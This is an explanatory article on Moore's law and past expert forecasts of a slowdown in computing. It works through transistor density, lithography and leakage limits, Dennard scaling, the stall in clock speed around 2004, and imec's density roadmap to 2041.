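# Expert predictions of a slowdown in computing progress, and what hardware trends show

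## What counts as progress in computing, and how a growth rate is calculated

For more than half a century, engineers have improved computing hardware by large and fairly regular yearly percentages. The best-known description of this improvement is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Experts have repeatedly predicted that the improvement was about to slow or end. Whether they were right depends on which improvement they meant, because a new chip can hold more transistors without running any faster, and a faster chip can cost so much more that it provides no more computing per dollar.

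### Transistors, nodes, cycles and FLOPs

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and circuits of many transistors store data and do arithmetic. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires between them. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round platter of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it up. Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore then ran research, announced its first silicon chip in 1961, with four transistors. By 2015, manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion on one chip, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by the lithography specialist Chris Mack.

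A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as "5 nm" or "3 nm" (a nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre). In the early 1990s the industry began naming nodes after the size of the features it was printing, but the names no longer match any real length. At the "5 nm" node, for example, the industry's own roadmap puts neighbouring transistor gates 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 36 nm apart, according to *Moore on Moore*, an essay on the history of Moore's law in the newsletter The Chip Letter. The names therefore don't show how many more transistors fit on a "3 nm" chip than on a "5 nm" one. That comparison requires the transistor density, which is the number of transistors per square millimetre.

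A processor works in step with a regular electrical signal, its clock, and one tick of that signal is a clock cycle. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, given in gigahertz (billions per second). It doesn't measure how much the processor does in each cycle. According to Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the Intel 8088, the processor in early personal computers, took 12 cycles on average to carry out one instruction, while processors of the early 2000s could carry out three or more per cycle.

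A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with fractions, such as 2.5 × 0.3. FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, is the usual measure of computing speed. A chip's FLOP/s depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. A chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, so FLOP/s figures are comparable only for the same format.

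### Moore's two forecasts

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracks the number of components per chip at which each component costs least to make in a given year. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. Eventually defects spoil so many of the larger circuits that the cost per component rises. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make. He wrote that the number had roughly doubled every year and saw no reason to expect that rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, he projected 65,000 components in 1975 (ten doublings from 64 give 65,536).

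Moore counted resistors, capacitors and diodes as "components" along with transistors, and the line he extended ran through only five points. When Scientific American asked him in 1997 whether he had believed in the extrapolation, he said he had no real feeling for its precision (*Gordon E. Moore*, 1997). He had wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revisited his forecast and split the growth since 1959 into factors that multiply together. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32 times, for a combined factor of 640. Yearly doubling required a factor of about 65,000, so he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant mostly the removal of wasted space between components.

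In doublings, a factor of 20 is 4.3, a factor of 32 is 5, and a factor of 100 is 6.6. They add up to 16 doublings in 16 years, or one a year. Moore thought cleverness was nearly used up, because Intel was preparing a type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD), with hardly any wasted space left. Without the 6.6 doublings from cleverness, 9.3 remain, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The figures differ because he had rounded, treating cleverness as half of the total for simplicity, as he explained in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006).

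Moore himself predicted a slowdown early on, and he got the new rate about right, but for the wrong reason. CCD memories were very sensitive to radiation from their own packaging, and Intel gave them up. He had expected the slowdown to begin after five years, but it began immediately.

The accuracy of the 1965 forecast is less settled. Mack counts some 32,000 components on the CCD chip of 1975 and calls Moore nearly right. Tuomi is more critical, noting that the chip stored 16,384 bits, that Moore's calculation treated it as if it had about 64,000 components, and that Intel withdrew it so quickly that it is very unlikely to have been the cheapest way to buy a component. Tuomi has the better case on the literal wording of the forecast. But at one doubling a year, an error of two to four times is an error of one or two years in a ten-year forecast. Tuomi's more lasting point is that Moore had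 moved from forecasting the size of the cheapest chip in 1965 to plotting the most complex chips anyone made by 1975.

### How the phrase came to cover speed and price

Moore's law is most often quoted as a doubling of transistor counts every 18 months, but later writers took that figure from a forecast of computer performance. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Scientific American. He credited the figure to Dave House, an Intel colleague. The Chip Letter reproduces Moore's account of House's reasoning, which was that transistor counts were doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. If performance is simply count times speed, House's figure requires transistors to get about 12% faster every year, on top of the 41% yearly growth in their number.

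A six-month error in the doubling time makes a large difference over three decades. Tuomi started from Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and projected the count forward to 2000. Doubling every 18 months overshot the 42 million transistors of the real Pentium 4 by about 1.4 billion, while doubling every two years overshot by about 10 million.

Tuomi found that writers in the 1990s broadened Moore's law in three further steps. Some applied it to a chip's processing power, which also depends on clock speed and the quality of the design. Others applied it to computing power in general, which includes memory, disks and software. The broadest version was that the price of computing power halves every 18 months, which also depends on competition and how sellers set prices. Any of these claims might be true, but data on transistor counts cannot establish them.

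Some writers also treat transistor count and transistor density as the same thing. Fortune (2024) describes the number of transistors on a chip as "basically transistor density", and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) uses the word density for a chart of counts. But counts have grown faster than density because chips have become larger. By The Chip Letter's figures, an Intel 8080 processor of the 1970s measured 20 square millimetres and Apple's M1 Max measures 425. With no gain in density, that increase in area would still multiply the transistor count by 21, which is equivalent to almost nine years of doubling every two years.

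By 2006 Moore had given up policing the term, which he wrote that people used for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes the law as "a fluid idea whose definition changes over time" and concludes that it cannot end and only takes new forms. Tuomi, by contrast, holds that it cannot end because it was never valid. On either view the law is useless as a test, because no measurement could contradict a forecaster who says only that Moore's law is over or that it is alive.

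### From a growth rate to a doubling time

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its yearly growth rate and its doubling time are two ways of writing one number. Call the growth rate *g*, so that 41% is 0.41. After *T* years the quantity has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*, and setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For 41% growth, ln 1.41 is about 0.344, and 0.693 / 0.344 is about two years.

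| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 18 months | 59% | 102 times |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 16 times |
| 4.1 years | 18% | 5.4 times |

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, steady growth of this kind appears as a straight line, and a bend in the line means the growth rate has changed.

The annual growth factor between two measurements is the nth root of the later divided by the earlier, where n is the number of years between them. Brenner's 2001 letter to *Physics Today*, *More on Moore's Law*, gives about 29,000 transistors for Intel's processors in 1980 and about 1.2 million in 1990. That is a 41-fold increase in ten years, equivalent to 45% a year or a doubling every 1.9 years. Brenner used these figures to show that the 18-month doubling time no longer fitted. He also converted an industry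 roadmap's 24-fold growth over ten years into a doubling time of "about 2.5 years", but the same calculation gives 2.2. Quoted doubling times are worth recomputing when the underlying numbers are available.

A calculated growth rate also depends on how each product is dated. Tuomi gives the example of the 16-kilobit memory chip, which became available in 1976 but reached its highest sales volumes around 1983. Dating one chip by its launch and another by its best-selling year can therefore move a point by about seven years, enough to change the slope of a short series substantially.

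### Performance per dollar as a product

Moore's method of 1975 extends to the quantity that buyers of computing care about most:

performance per dollar = (transistor density × chip area × operations per transistor per cycle × clock speed) / price

Transistor density times chip area gives the transistor count. Operations per transistor per cycle is a tiny fraction because one multiplication takes many transistors, and many others only store or move data. It measures how well the design uses its transistors, but it also rises when the chip works on numbers with fewer bits. Multiplying operations per cycle by clock speed gives FLOP/s. The price should be adjusted for inflation.

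Because logarithms turn products into sums, the logarithm of performance per dollar is the sum of the logarithms of the four factors in the numerator, minus the logarithm of the price. Growth rates combine in the same way if each is written as ln(1 + *g*). Plain percentages do not add like this. If one factor grows 30% and another grows 20%, their product grows 56%, because 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56.

The next table gives invented numbers for an imaginary line of chips in two successive periods, with the logarithmic rate in brackets.

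| Factor (invented figures) | Yearly growth, first period | Yearly growth, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 30% (0.262) | 20% (0.182) |
| Chip area | 5% (0.049) | 5% (0.049) |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | 0% (0) | 20% (0.182) |
| Clock speed | 20% (0.182) | 0% (0) |
| Price (subtract) | 5% (0.049) | 5% (0.049) |
| Performance per dollar | 56% (0.445) | 44% (0.365) |

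In the second period, clock speed has stopped rising and density is growing a third more slowly. Performance per dollar still doubles every 1.9 years, compared with 1.6 before, because better design has made up for most of the loss. Someone tracking only clock speed would conclude that progress had ended, even though buyers would barely notice the slowdown. The design gains may not last. If they also stopped and everything else stayed as in the second period, performance per dollar would grow by only 20% a year and take 3.8 years to double.

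Actual rates combine the same way. Mack estimated that over the decade before 2015, the cost of making each unit area of finished silicon rose about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank about 25% a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so the cost of a transistor fell about 17% a year.

### Three meanings of "slowdown"

In September 2022, Jensen Huang, head of the AI chip company Nvidia, said that Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it "alive and well". Disputes like this are confusing partly because people use "slowdown" to mean a lower growth rate, a complete stop, or growth that falls short of an earlier forecast.

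When a growth rate falls, the quantity still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year. Feldman (2017), writing for the supercomputer ranking TOP500, said that the old cycle of doubling transistor density every 18 months to two years was over, but that transistors would keep shrinking at a slower pace. Moore's 1975 revision also forecast a lower growth rate.

A stop is a much stronger claim than a slowdown, and it usually rests on a physical limit, as it did for the experts who, according to Fortune, expected the end in 2010 and then in 2020. Such dates are very sensitive to the estimate of the limit. At one doubling every two years, a tenfold error in the limit shifts the date by almost seven years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Tuomi wrote that the shift would be a few months at most, which cannot be right.

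Growth can miss a forecast and still be fast. Fortune declares Moore's law "no longer valid" because transistor counts have stopped doubling every two years, but a doubling every two and a half years would fit that description and is still growth of 32% a year. Growth can also seem to miss a forecast when its rate hasn't changed. If the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years. Someone who believes the 18-month version of the law expects it to grow 102-fold, so it seems to fall short by two thirds.

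## Transistor density: the limits experts predicted and what happened

Experts who predicted that computing progress would stop completely usually gave a physical reason why engineers could not make transistors any smaller. Transistor density, rather than transistor count, is therefore the right measure for judging those predictions.

In the transistors used in nearly all chips today, current flows along a strip of silicon, the channel, from one contact (the source) to another (the drain). An electrode called the gate lies over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator, and the voltage on the gate switches the current on and off. Manufacturers make these structures by lithography, in which a lens projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shrinking transistors could fail because lithography cannot print finer lines, because current leaks through or underneath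 the gate, or because very small transistors vary too much from one to the next.

Forecasts in the 1960s dealt more with quantity than with limits. In 1964, Patrick Haggerty of the chipmaker Texas Instruments predicted how many logic gates (small circuits that each carry out one logical step) the industry would produce a decade later. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, call his figure a large underestimate. Predictions of a physical limit followed in the 1970s.

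### The resolution of light

In 1977 some people in the industry called for the end of optical lithography, and in 1986 others pronounced it dead, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), an account of a panel of chip engineers. The physical worry about optical lithography is blur. Light spreads as it passes through a lens, so lines much narrower than its wavelength run together. The standard formula is

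smallest line width = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the mask, the coating and the lighting. With 436 nm blue light from a mercury lamp, an aperture of 0.3 and a *k* of 0.8, the narrowest printable line is about 1.2 micrometres wide. If those three numbers had stayed fixed, optical lithography would have reached its limit in the 1980s.

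Engineers changed all three. They replaced the lamps with excimer lasers, which emit deep ultraviolet light at 248 nm and later 193 nm. Burg and Ausubel recount that researchers demonstrated the method in 1982 and manufacturers adopted it in the 1990s. Lens makers raised the aperture, first with bigger lenses and then by immersion, filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. Light can leave the lens at a steeper angle into water than into air, which raised the aperture from just under 1 to 1.35. Mask designers lowered *k* by distorting the pattern to cancel part of the blur. For a single exposure *k* cannot go below 0.25, so the limit at this wavelength and aperture is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

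Manufacturers get past that limit with the same light by splitting the pattern across two exposures. They print every second line, then shift by half the spacing and print the lines in between. This can halve the distance between lines, but it adds manufacturing steps and requires very precise alignment.

When the smallest features on commercial chips measured about 2 micrometres, a National Academies publication raised the question of whether engineers could project future chips with features of 0.2 micrometres. By 2005, Intel was shipping a processor made with a 90 nm (0.09 micrometre) process.

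Forecasters also misjudged when the replacement for deep ultraviolet light would arrive. Adam Brand of the equipment maker Applied Materials told the 2014 panel that he had seen extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light presented as the next big thing in 2002. Twelve years later the industry was still postponing it. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), in the newsletter Always Be Curious, EUV enabled the jump from the 7 nm node to today's most advanced ones. Its wavelength is 13.5 nm, about one-fourteenth that of the earlier lasers. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Machines with an aperture of 0.33 print 13 nm lines, a *k* of 0.32, and newer ones with an aperture of 0.55 print 8 nm lines. The Dutch manufacturer ASML shipped the first of the newer machines to Intel in December 2023.

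Any prediction in 1977 that optical lithography was finished was about forty years early. The formula correctly describes the blur. The mistake was to treat its inputs as constants.

### Leakage through the gate insulator

By the 1990s the warnings concerned the transistor itself. The National Academies' *Appendix D Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, drawing on a 1995 analysis by the engineer James Meindl, put the shortest workable channel at about 100 nm. As a channel gets shorter, the drain voltage begins to open it even when the gate is off, so the transistor no longer switches off properly. Engineers can restore the gate's control by thinning the insulator between the gate and the channel. But electrons can cross a very thin insulator by quantum tunnelling, and this leakage grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner. The 100 nm estimate assumed that the silicon dioxide insulator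 could be no thinner than 3.0 nm.

Within about five years, Timp and colleagues (2000) published an electron-microscope image of a transistor with a 35 nm gate and an insulator about 1.2 nm thick. It was a single research device, but its dimensions were far below both numbers. The 3.0 nm figure depended on how much leakage designers were willing to accept, and they later accepted more. The estimate also assumed that dopants, the small amounts of other elements added to silicon to set how it conducts, were spread evenly through the channel. In 2002 the engineer Yuan Taur proposed arranging the dopants unevenly to shorten the channel further.

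Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, named three fundamental limits: tunnelling through the insulator, the loss of gate control in short channels, and the thermal energy of electrons. At room temperature, some electrons always have enough energy to cross a switched-off channel, and each tenfold cut in that leakage takes about 0.06 volts of gate voltage. Supply voltages therefore cannot keep falling as transistors shrink. Taur predicted that power use, both in operation and on standby, would rise steeply below the 100 nm generation. Unlike Meindl's 100 nm prediction, this one largely came true, and the rise in power use affected clock speed far more than density.

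Chipmakers reduced tunnelling by changing the insulator. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, κ (kappa), divided by its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9, while hafnium-based materials have a κ of around 20. A 5 nm hafnium-based layer therefore gives the gate about as much control as 1 nm of silicon dioxide, and it is thick enough to block most of the tunnelling. Burg and Ausubel list these "high-k" insulators among the changes that kept density rising after 2000, although more slowly than before.

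### Defects, fins and single atoms

Around 2004, engineers often showed a chart in which yield, the share of chips that work, fell with each new node. If that had continued, making chips denser would have become pointless. John Kibarian of the software company PDF Solutions told the 2014 panel that some of the extrapolations had missed two developments. Manufacturers were adding layers to their chips more slowly than the forecasters assumed, and they had reduced the number of defects in each layer. The 28 nm process, five nodes after 180 nm, had a reputation for good yields.

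Variation between transistors was a harder problem. Van Meter (2013), in *Quantum Computing's Classical Problem, Classical Computing's Quantum Problem*, noted that older models could treat dopants as spread evenly, but that individual dopant atoms now mattered and were hard to place. The number of dopant atoms in a channel varies randomly by roughly its square root, which is about 1% for channels with 10,000 atoms and about 10% for channels with 100. With so few atoms, two transistors with the same design can switch at noticeably different voltages.

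The fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, eased both this problem and the loss of gate control. In a flat transistor the gate acts on the channel only from above, while in a FinFET the channel is a thin upright wall of silicon with the gate wrapped around three sides. Because the wall is so thin, the gate can control it with few or no dopants, which removes much of the random variation. The gate-all-around transistor extends this design by replacing the wall with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each with the gate on all four sides.

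Rob Aitken of the chip designer ARM told the 2014 panel that fins looked good down to 10 nm and still workable at 7 nm, though they might start to reach their limits there. He thought transistors with gates on all sides, called gate-all-around, might come at 5 nm. He was right about the order but slightly early. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others, kept fins through its 5 nm and 3 nm nodes and adopted gate-all-around transistors only at 2 nm.

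Van Meter took a middle position. He pointed out that earlier predictions of an end to Moore's law had often rested on engineering or economic problems that engineers then overcame, but they could not change the size of atoms. The repeating unit of a silicon crystal is 0.54 nm wide, so a 22 nm feature spans about 40 of them. The industry's roadmap at the time projected a smallest structure of 5.8 nm for 2026, which would span about 11. Van Meter concluded that density growth in a flat layout "must end within the next human generation".

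As of 2026, the finest wires at the 2 nm node repeat every 22 nm, so a wire and the gap beside it are each about 11 nm wide. If the roadmap meant printed lines, the industry has fallen well short of it. Some layers inside a transistor are thinner than 5.8 nm, but manufacturers deposit those layers rather than print them. The date in Van Meter's own forecast is still years away.

### Density and count on Intel's chips

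Van Meter also estimated that density growth had slowed in the mid-2000s, from a doubling every 24 months to one about every 36 months. Burg and Ausubel studied density more systematically, using data from 1959 to 2013 on early Fairchild circuits and Intel processors. They kept only the densest product of each year to show what the manufacturer could do at the time.

One analysis found that transistor count doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two rates. But chip area also grew, doubling every 8.3 years, so density doubled more slowly, every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months from 1973.

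Transistor count later doubled every 25 months (0.48 doublings a year), while chip area doubled every 8.3 years (0.12 doublings a year). Density therefore grew by the difference, 0.36 doublings a year, or one every 33 months. Larger chips supplied a quarter of the growth in transistor count. Over ten years at these rates, transistor count grows about 28-fold and density about 12-fold.

Two Intel processors that Van Meter mentions show the same gap over a longer period. The 4004 of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and was made in a 10-micrometre process. A 2005 processor made in a 90-nanometre process had 1.7 billion, about 740,000 times as many. Lines 111 times narrower would by themselves allow about 12,300 (111²) times as many transistors in the same area. The remaining factor of 60 came from larger chips and tighter layouts.

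A manufacturer can hide a slowdown in density for a while by making larger chips. If density doubles every three years instead of every two, the transistor count can still double every two years as long as chip area doubles every six. After twelve years the chips are four times as large. Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* that larger chips have lower yields, which raises their price.

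### Steady growth or a series of S-curves

Burg and Ausubel also questioned whether density had grown at a steady rate at all. Their alternative was the logistic curve, or S-curve:

density = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *τ*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the steepness of the curve, and *τ* is the year when density reaches half the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential at first, slows around the midpoint and then flattens. The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is ln 81 / *r*, or 5.5 years if *r* is 0.8 per year. Adding several such curves produces a staircase, with each new technology starting to climb as the previous one levels off.

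Burg and Ausubel compared models by a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Exponential growth at two successive rates scored −26, two S-curves scored −40, and six S-curves scored −46. The midpoints of the six S-curves, or waves of growth, fall around 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three years. They tentatively link the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate for the wave around 1980 and deep ultraviolet lasers for the one around 2008.

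The evidence against a perfectly smooth exponential is good. The errors of the exponential fit were not random, and every point since 1999 lay above the fitted line. The evidence for six waves is weaker. The procedure that located the waves looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches, so it was likely to find some. Six S-curves also need 18 parameters, and the series has at most 55 points, one for each year from 1959 to 2013. One company's products tend to move in steps regardless, because a company introduces a new process every few years and then sells chips made with it.

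Burg and Ausubel also found that miniaturisation had slowed markedly since 2000. This is consistent with all the points since 1999 lying above the exponential line, because density can remain above its long-run trend after a surge, such as the wave centred on 1999, while its growth rate falls. From the midpoints of the six waves, they projected that density would level off after one or possibly two more waves. They called this projection speculative, which is appropriate for a curve fitted to only six points.

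Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas in 2014. For later years, Burg and Ausubel had only unofficial estimates that they could not confirm. The longest public series on density therefore ends just before the years most debated today.

### Processors and graphics chips since 2000

Sun and colleagues covered a wider range of products, with data on 2,102 processors and 1,929 graphics chips that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had released since January 2000. They found that transistor counts were still rising exponentially and concluded that Moore's law remained valid.

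Because Intel's data were missing, the study covered density and area only for graphics chips made by TSMC. Chips from the same process node had similar densities, whoever designed them, so density depended mostly on the node. But according to the study, shrinking transistors "alone cannot keep up with Moore's Law". The largest graphics chips made up the difference by also growing in area.

Two of their choices make the conclusion weaker than it sounds. They gave Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but tested only whether transistor counts still grew exponentially, which is possible at any doubling time. They also counted several chips in one package as a single chip, reasoning that programmers can use them as one. That makes sense for computer users, but in a test of Moore's law it lets a manufacturer raise the transistor count of a "chip" by putting more chips in the package.

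Well-informed people can disagree about whether Moore's law has slowed because some look at transistor counts per chip, which have followed the same trend for decades, while others look at density, which has grown more slowly. An extreme example of the difference is Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip that occupies most of a wafer. Its 1.2 trillion transistors put it far above the trend in counts, but Burg and Ausubel also report that it was 56 times the size of the largest graphics chip. Dividing 1.2 trillion by 56 gives about 21 billion transistors for each area of that size, which is roughly what a large graphics chip of the time already held, so the Cerebras chip's density was ordinary.

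### TSMC's next nodes and on-chip memory

TSMC's most advanced process is now its 2 nm node, N2. According to the Taiwanese news report *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* (2026), the company plans to start producing an improved version, N2P, in the second half of 2026 and to have A16 ready for production in the same period. The "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so A16 is nominally 1.6 nm. A14 is scheduled for 2028, and A13 and A12 for 2029.

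TSMC promises that A14 chips will run up to 15% faster than N2 chips at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. A13, a direct shrink of A14, fits the same circuits into 6% less area, which makes it about 6.4% denser. By comparison, density on Intel's chips has doubled every 33 months over the long run, or grown about 29% a year.

Logic circuits, which do the calculating, also shrink more readily than on-chip memory, called SRAM. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Wccftech, a technology news site, gives a cell area of 0.023 to 0.025 square micrometres at the 7 nm node of 2018, which allows at most 40 to 43 million bits per square millimetre, before any space for control circuits. It lists the cell area at the 3 nm node of 2023 only as stable. SRAM cells are hard to shrink partly because they rely on closely matched transistors, and matching gets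 harder as transistors get smaller.

When memory doesn't shrink, a chip's overall density rises less than the density of its logic. Suppose memory takes up half of a chip and stays the same size, while the logic in the other half becomes 1.5 times denser. The new chip needs 0.5 + 0.5/1.5 = 0.83 of the old area, so its overall density rises by only 20%.

In 2000 the industry's roadmap overestimated memory's share of a chip, predicting that SRAM would cover 94% by 2014, according to a 2014 article in Semiconductor Engineering. Chip designers found many more uses for logic than the forecast assumed. They now plan to move much of the memory off the most expensive silicon and onto separate layers, either stacked or placed alongside. Always Be Curious reports plans to raise memory density on the layer that connects the chips in a package from about 40 million bits per square millimetre in 2026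 to about 300 million in 2041, doubling about every five years.

### imec's roadmap to 2041

The most detailed public forecast of density comes from imec, a Belgian research institute, which updated its roadmap in May 2026. According to 聯合新聞網, TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia, AMD and ASML helped draw it up. The roadmap is a plan for coordinating research as much as a prediction, and the organizations behind it have reasons to sound confident.

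The roadmap gives real dimensions for standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic. A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Its height depends on how many rows of wires run across it. Multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a measure of how much area a circuit needs. The table combines dimensions from Always Be Curious, TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) and the German blog post *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those dimensions.

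| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height | Density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.2 |
| A10 | about 2030 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.5 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.2 |

The planned dimensions would raise density by a factor of 3.2 in the twelve years from N2 to A3. If "2 nm" and "0.3 nm" were real lengths, the increase would be about 44-fold. A factor of 3.2 in twelve years is one doubling every seven years, less than half the pace Van Meter gave for the period after the mid-2000s. Designers may do better by fitting the same function into narrower cells or by stacking whole layers of logic, which the table leaves out. Even so, the industry's own plan shows a large slowdown in density growth.

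The gate pitch stays at 42 nm from A10 to A5, so density gains in those years have to come from shorter cells. imec's main way of shortening them is the complementary FET, or CFET. Logic circuits pair n-type and p-type transistors, which today sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up less of the chip's surface. Intel has said that its CFET experiments shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50%, equivalent to 1.4 to 2 times the density. Each further layer, however, makes it harder to remove heat.

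Some chipmakers already stack at a coarser scale. Huawei folds blocks of logic over one another in its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip and claims 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5% more than before, according to 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). Such figures measure transistors per area of the finished stack, so they are not directly comparable with the density of a single layer.

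CFETs are still in the laboratory. TSMC has demonstrated a test circuit with about 1,000 transistors, and no company has announced a date for mass production. Imec has changed its expected dates several times. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* reported a roadmap with CFETs arriving at A10 in 2028, and Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reported one that put them around 2032. The 2026 roadmap listed A7, in about 2033, as the likely starting point. In November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said that commercial CFETs would not arrive until the 0.5 nm generation in 2036. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* noted that the date for A3 has also slipped, from 2035 to 2038.

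## Clock speed and power: the slowdown that did arrive

Density growth slowed in the mid-2000s but continued. Clock speed, which had risen by about 30% a year since 1971, almost stopped rising at the end of 2004 because of heat. Until then, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without making the chip hotter. They relied on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues set out in 1974, which works only while the supply voltage falls along with transistor size.

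### How smaller transistors ran faster on the same power

A transistor's gate and the wires attached to it hold electric charge, and the circuit has to fill and empty them each time it switches. One such cycle takes an energy of *C* × *V*², where *C* is the capacitance (the charge held per volt) and *V* is the supply voltage. If *N* transistors switch *f* times a second, then

power = *N* × *C* × *V*² × *f*

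Only some of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle. Van Meter assumes about 10% in his estimates. If that share stays the same, it doesn't affect comparisons between generations.

If we divide the voltage and every length in the transistor, including the thickness of the gate insulator, by *k*, the capacitance falls by a factor of *k*, because it depends on the gate's area (which falls by *k*²) divided by the insulator's thickness (which falls by *k*). The current also falls by *k*, because the electric fields stay the same and the transistor is *k* times narrower. The switching time is the charge (*C* × *V*) divided by the current. Charge falls by *k*² and current by *k*, so the transistor switches *k* times faster and the clock can run *k* times faster.

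The energy of each switch, *C* × *V*², falls by a factor of *k*³. The clock runs *k* times faster, so the power per transistor falls by a factor of *k*². Since *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per square millimetre doesn't change.

A typical generation shrank lengths by about 30%, which makes *k* about 1.41. Each generation therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area and made them switch 41% faster, without increasing the total heat.

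### What happened when the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold too. But a lower threshold lets more current leak through transistors that are switched off, even when the chip is idle. At the thermal limit that Taur described, cutting the threshold by 0.06 volts multiplies the leakage by ten. In real transistors, the increase is somewhat smaller.

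Dennard's 1974 paper already warned that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired", as quoted in the research note *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* In 1995 Dennard and two IBM colleagues, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi, published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. According to the same note, they expected leakage to cause relatively little trouble until then, which was close to when it actually became a problem.

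The next table shows an imaginary processor over two generations. The processor starts with a 3 GHz clock, a 1.2-volt supply, a power density of 0.5 watts per square millimetre and an area of 310 square millimetres. In every column, transistor density doubles and clock speed rises by 41% each generation.

| After two generations | Voltage falls 30% per generation (Dennard) | Voltage falls 15% per generation | Voltage stays fixed |
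|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.6 V | 0.87 V | 1.2 V |
| Transistors per mm² | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Clock speed | 6 GHz | 6 GHz | 6 GHz |
| Energy per switch | 0.125 of the start | 0.26 of the start | 0.5 of the start |
| Power per mm² | 0.5 W | 1.04 W | 2.0 W |
| Power of the whole chip | 155 W | 324 W | 620 W |

The industry's 2007 roadmap put the affordable power limit at roughly 200 watts per chip. The imaginary processor stays below that limit under Dennard scaling, but uses three times as much power with a fixed voltage.

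These figures count only switching power, so leakage would add to them. The middle column shows that if the voltage falls by 15% per generation and the clock stays at 3 GHz, the power per square millimetre barely changes over two generations. Chipmakers did roughly this after 2004, adding transistors while keeping clock speeds nearly constant.

### Clock speed and single-thread performance before and after 2004

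The Intel 4004 of 1971 ran at about 0.7 MHz, according to the electronics site Hackaday. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, a 5,400-fold increase in 33 years, or one doubling every 2.7 years. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version. Its next line of desktop processors, the Core 2 of 2006, started at lower clock speeds but did more work per cycle.

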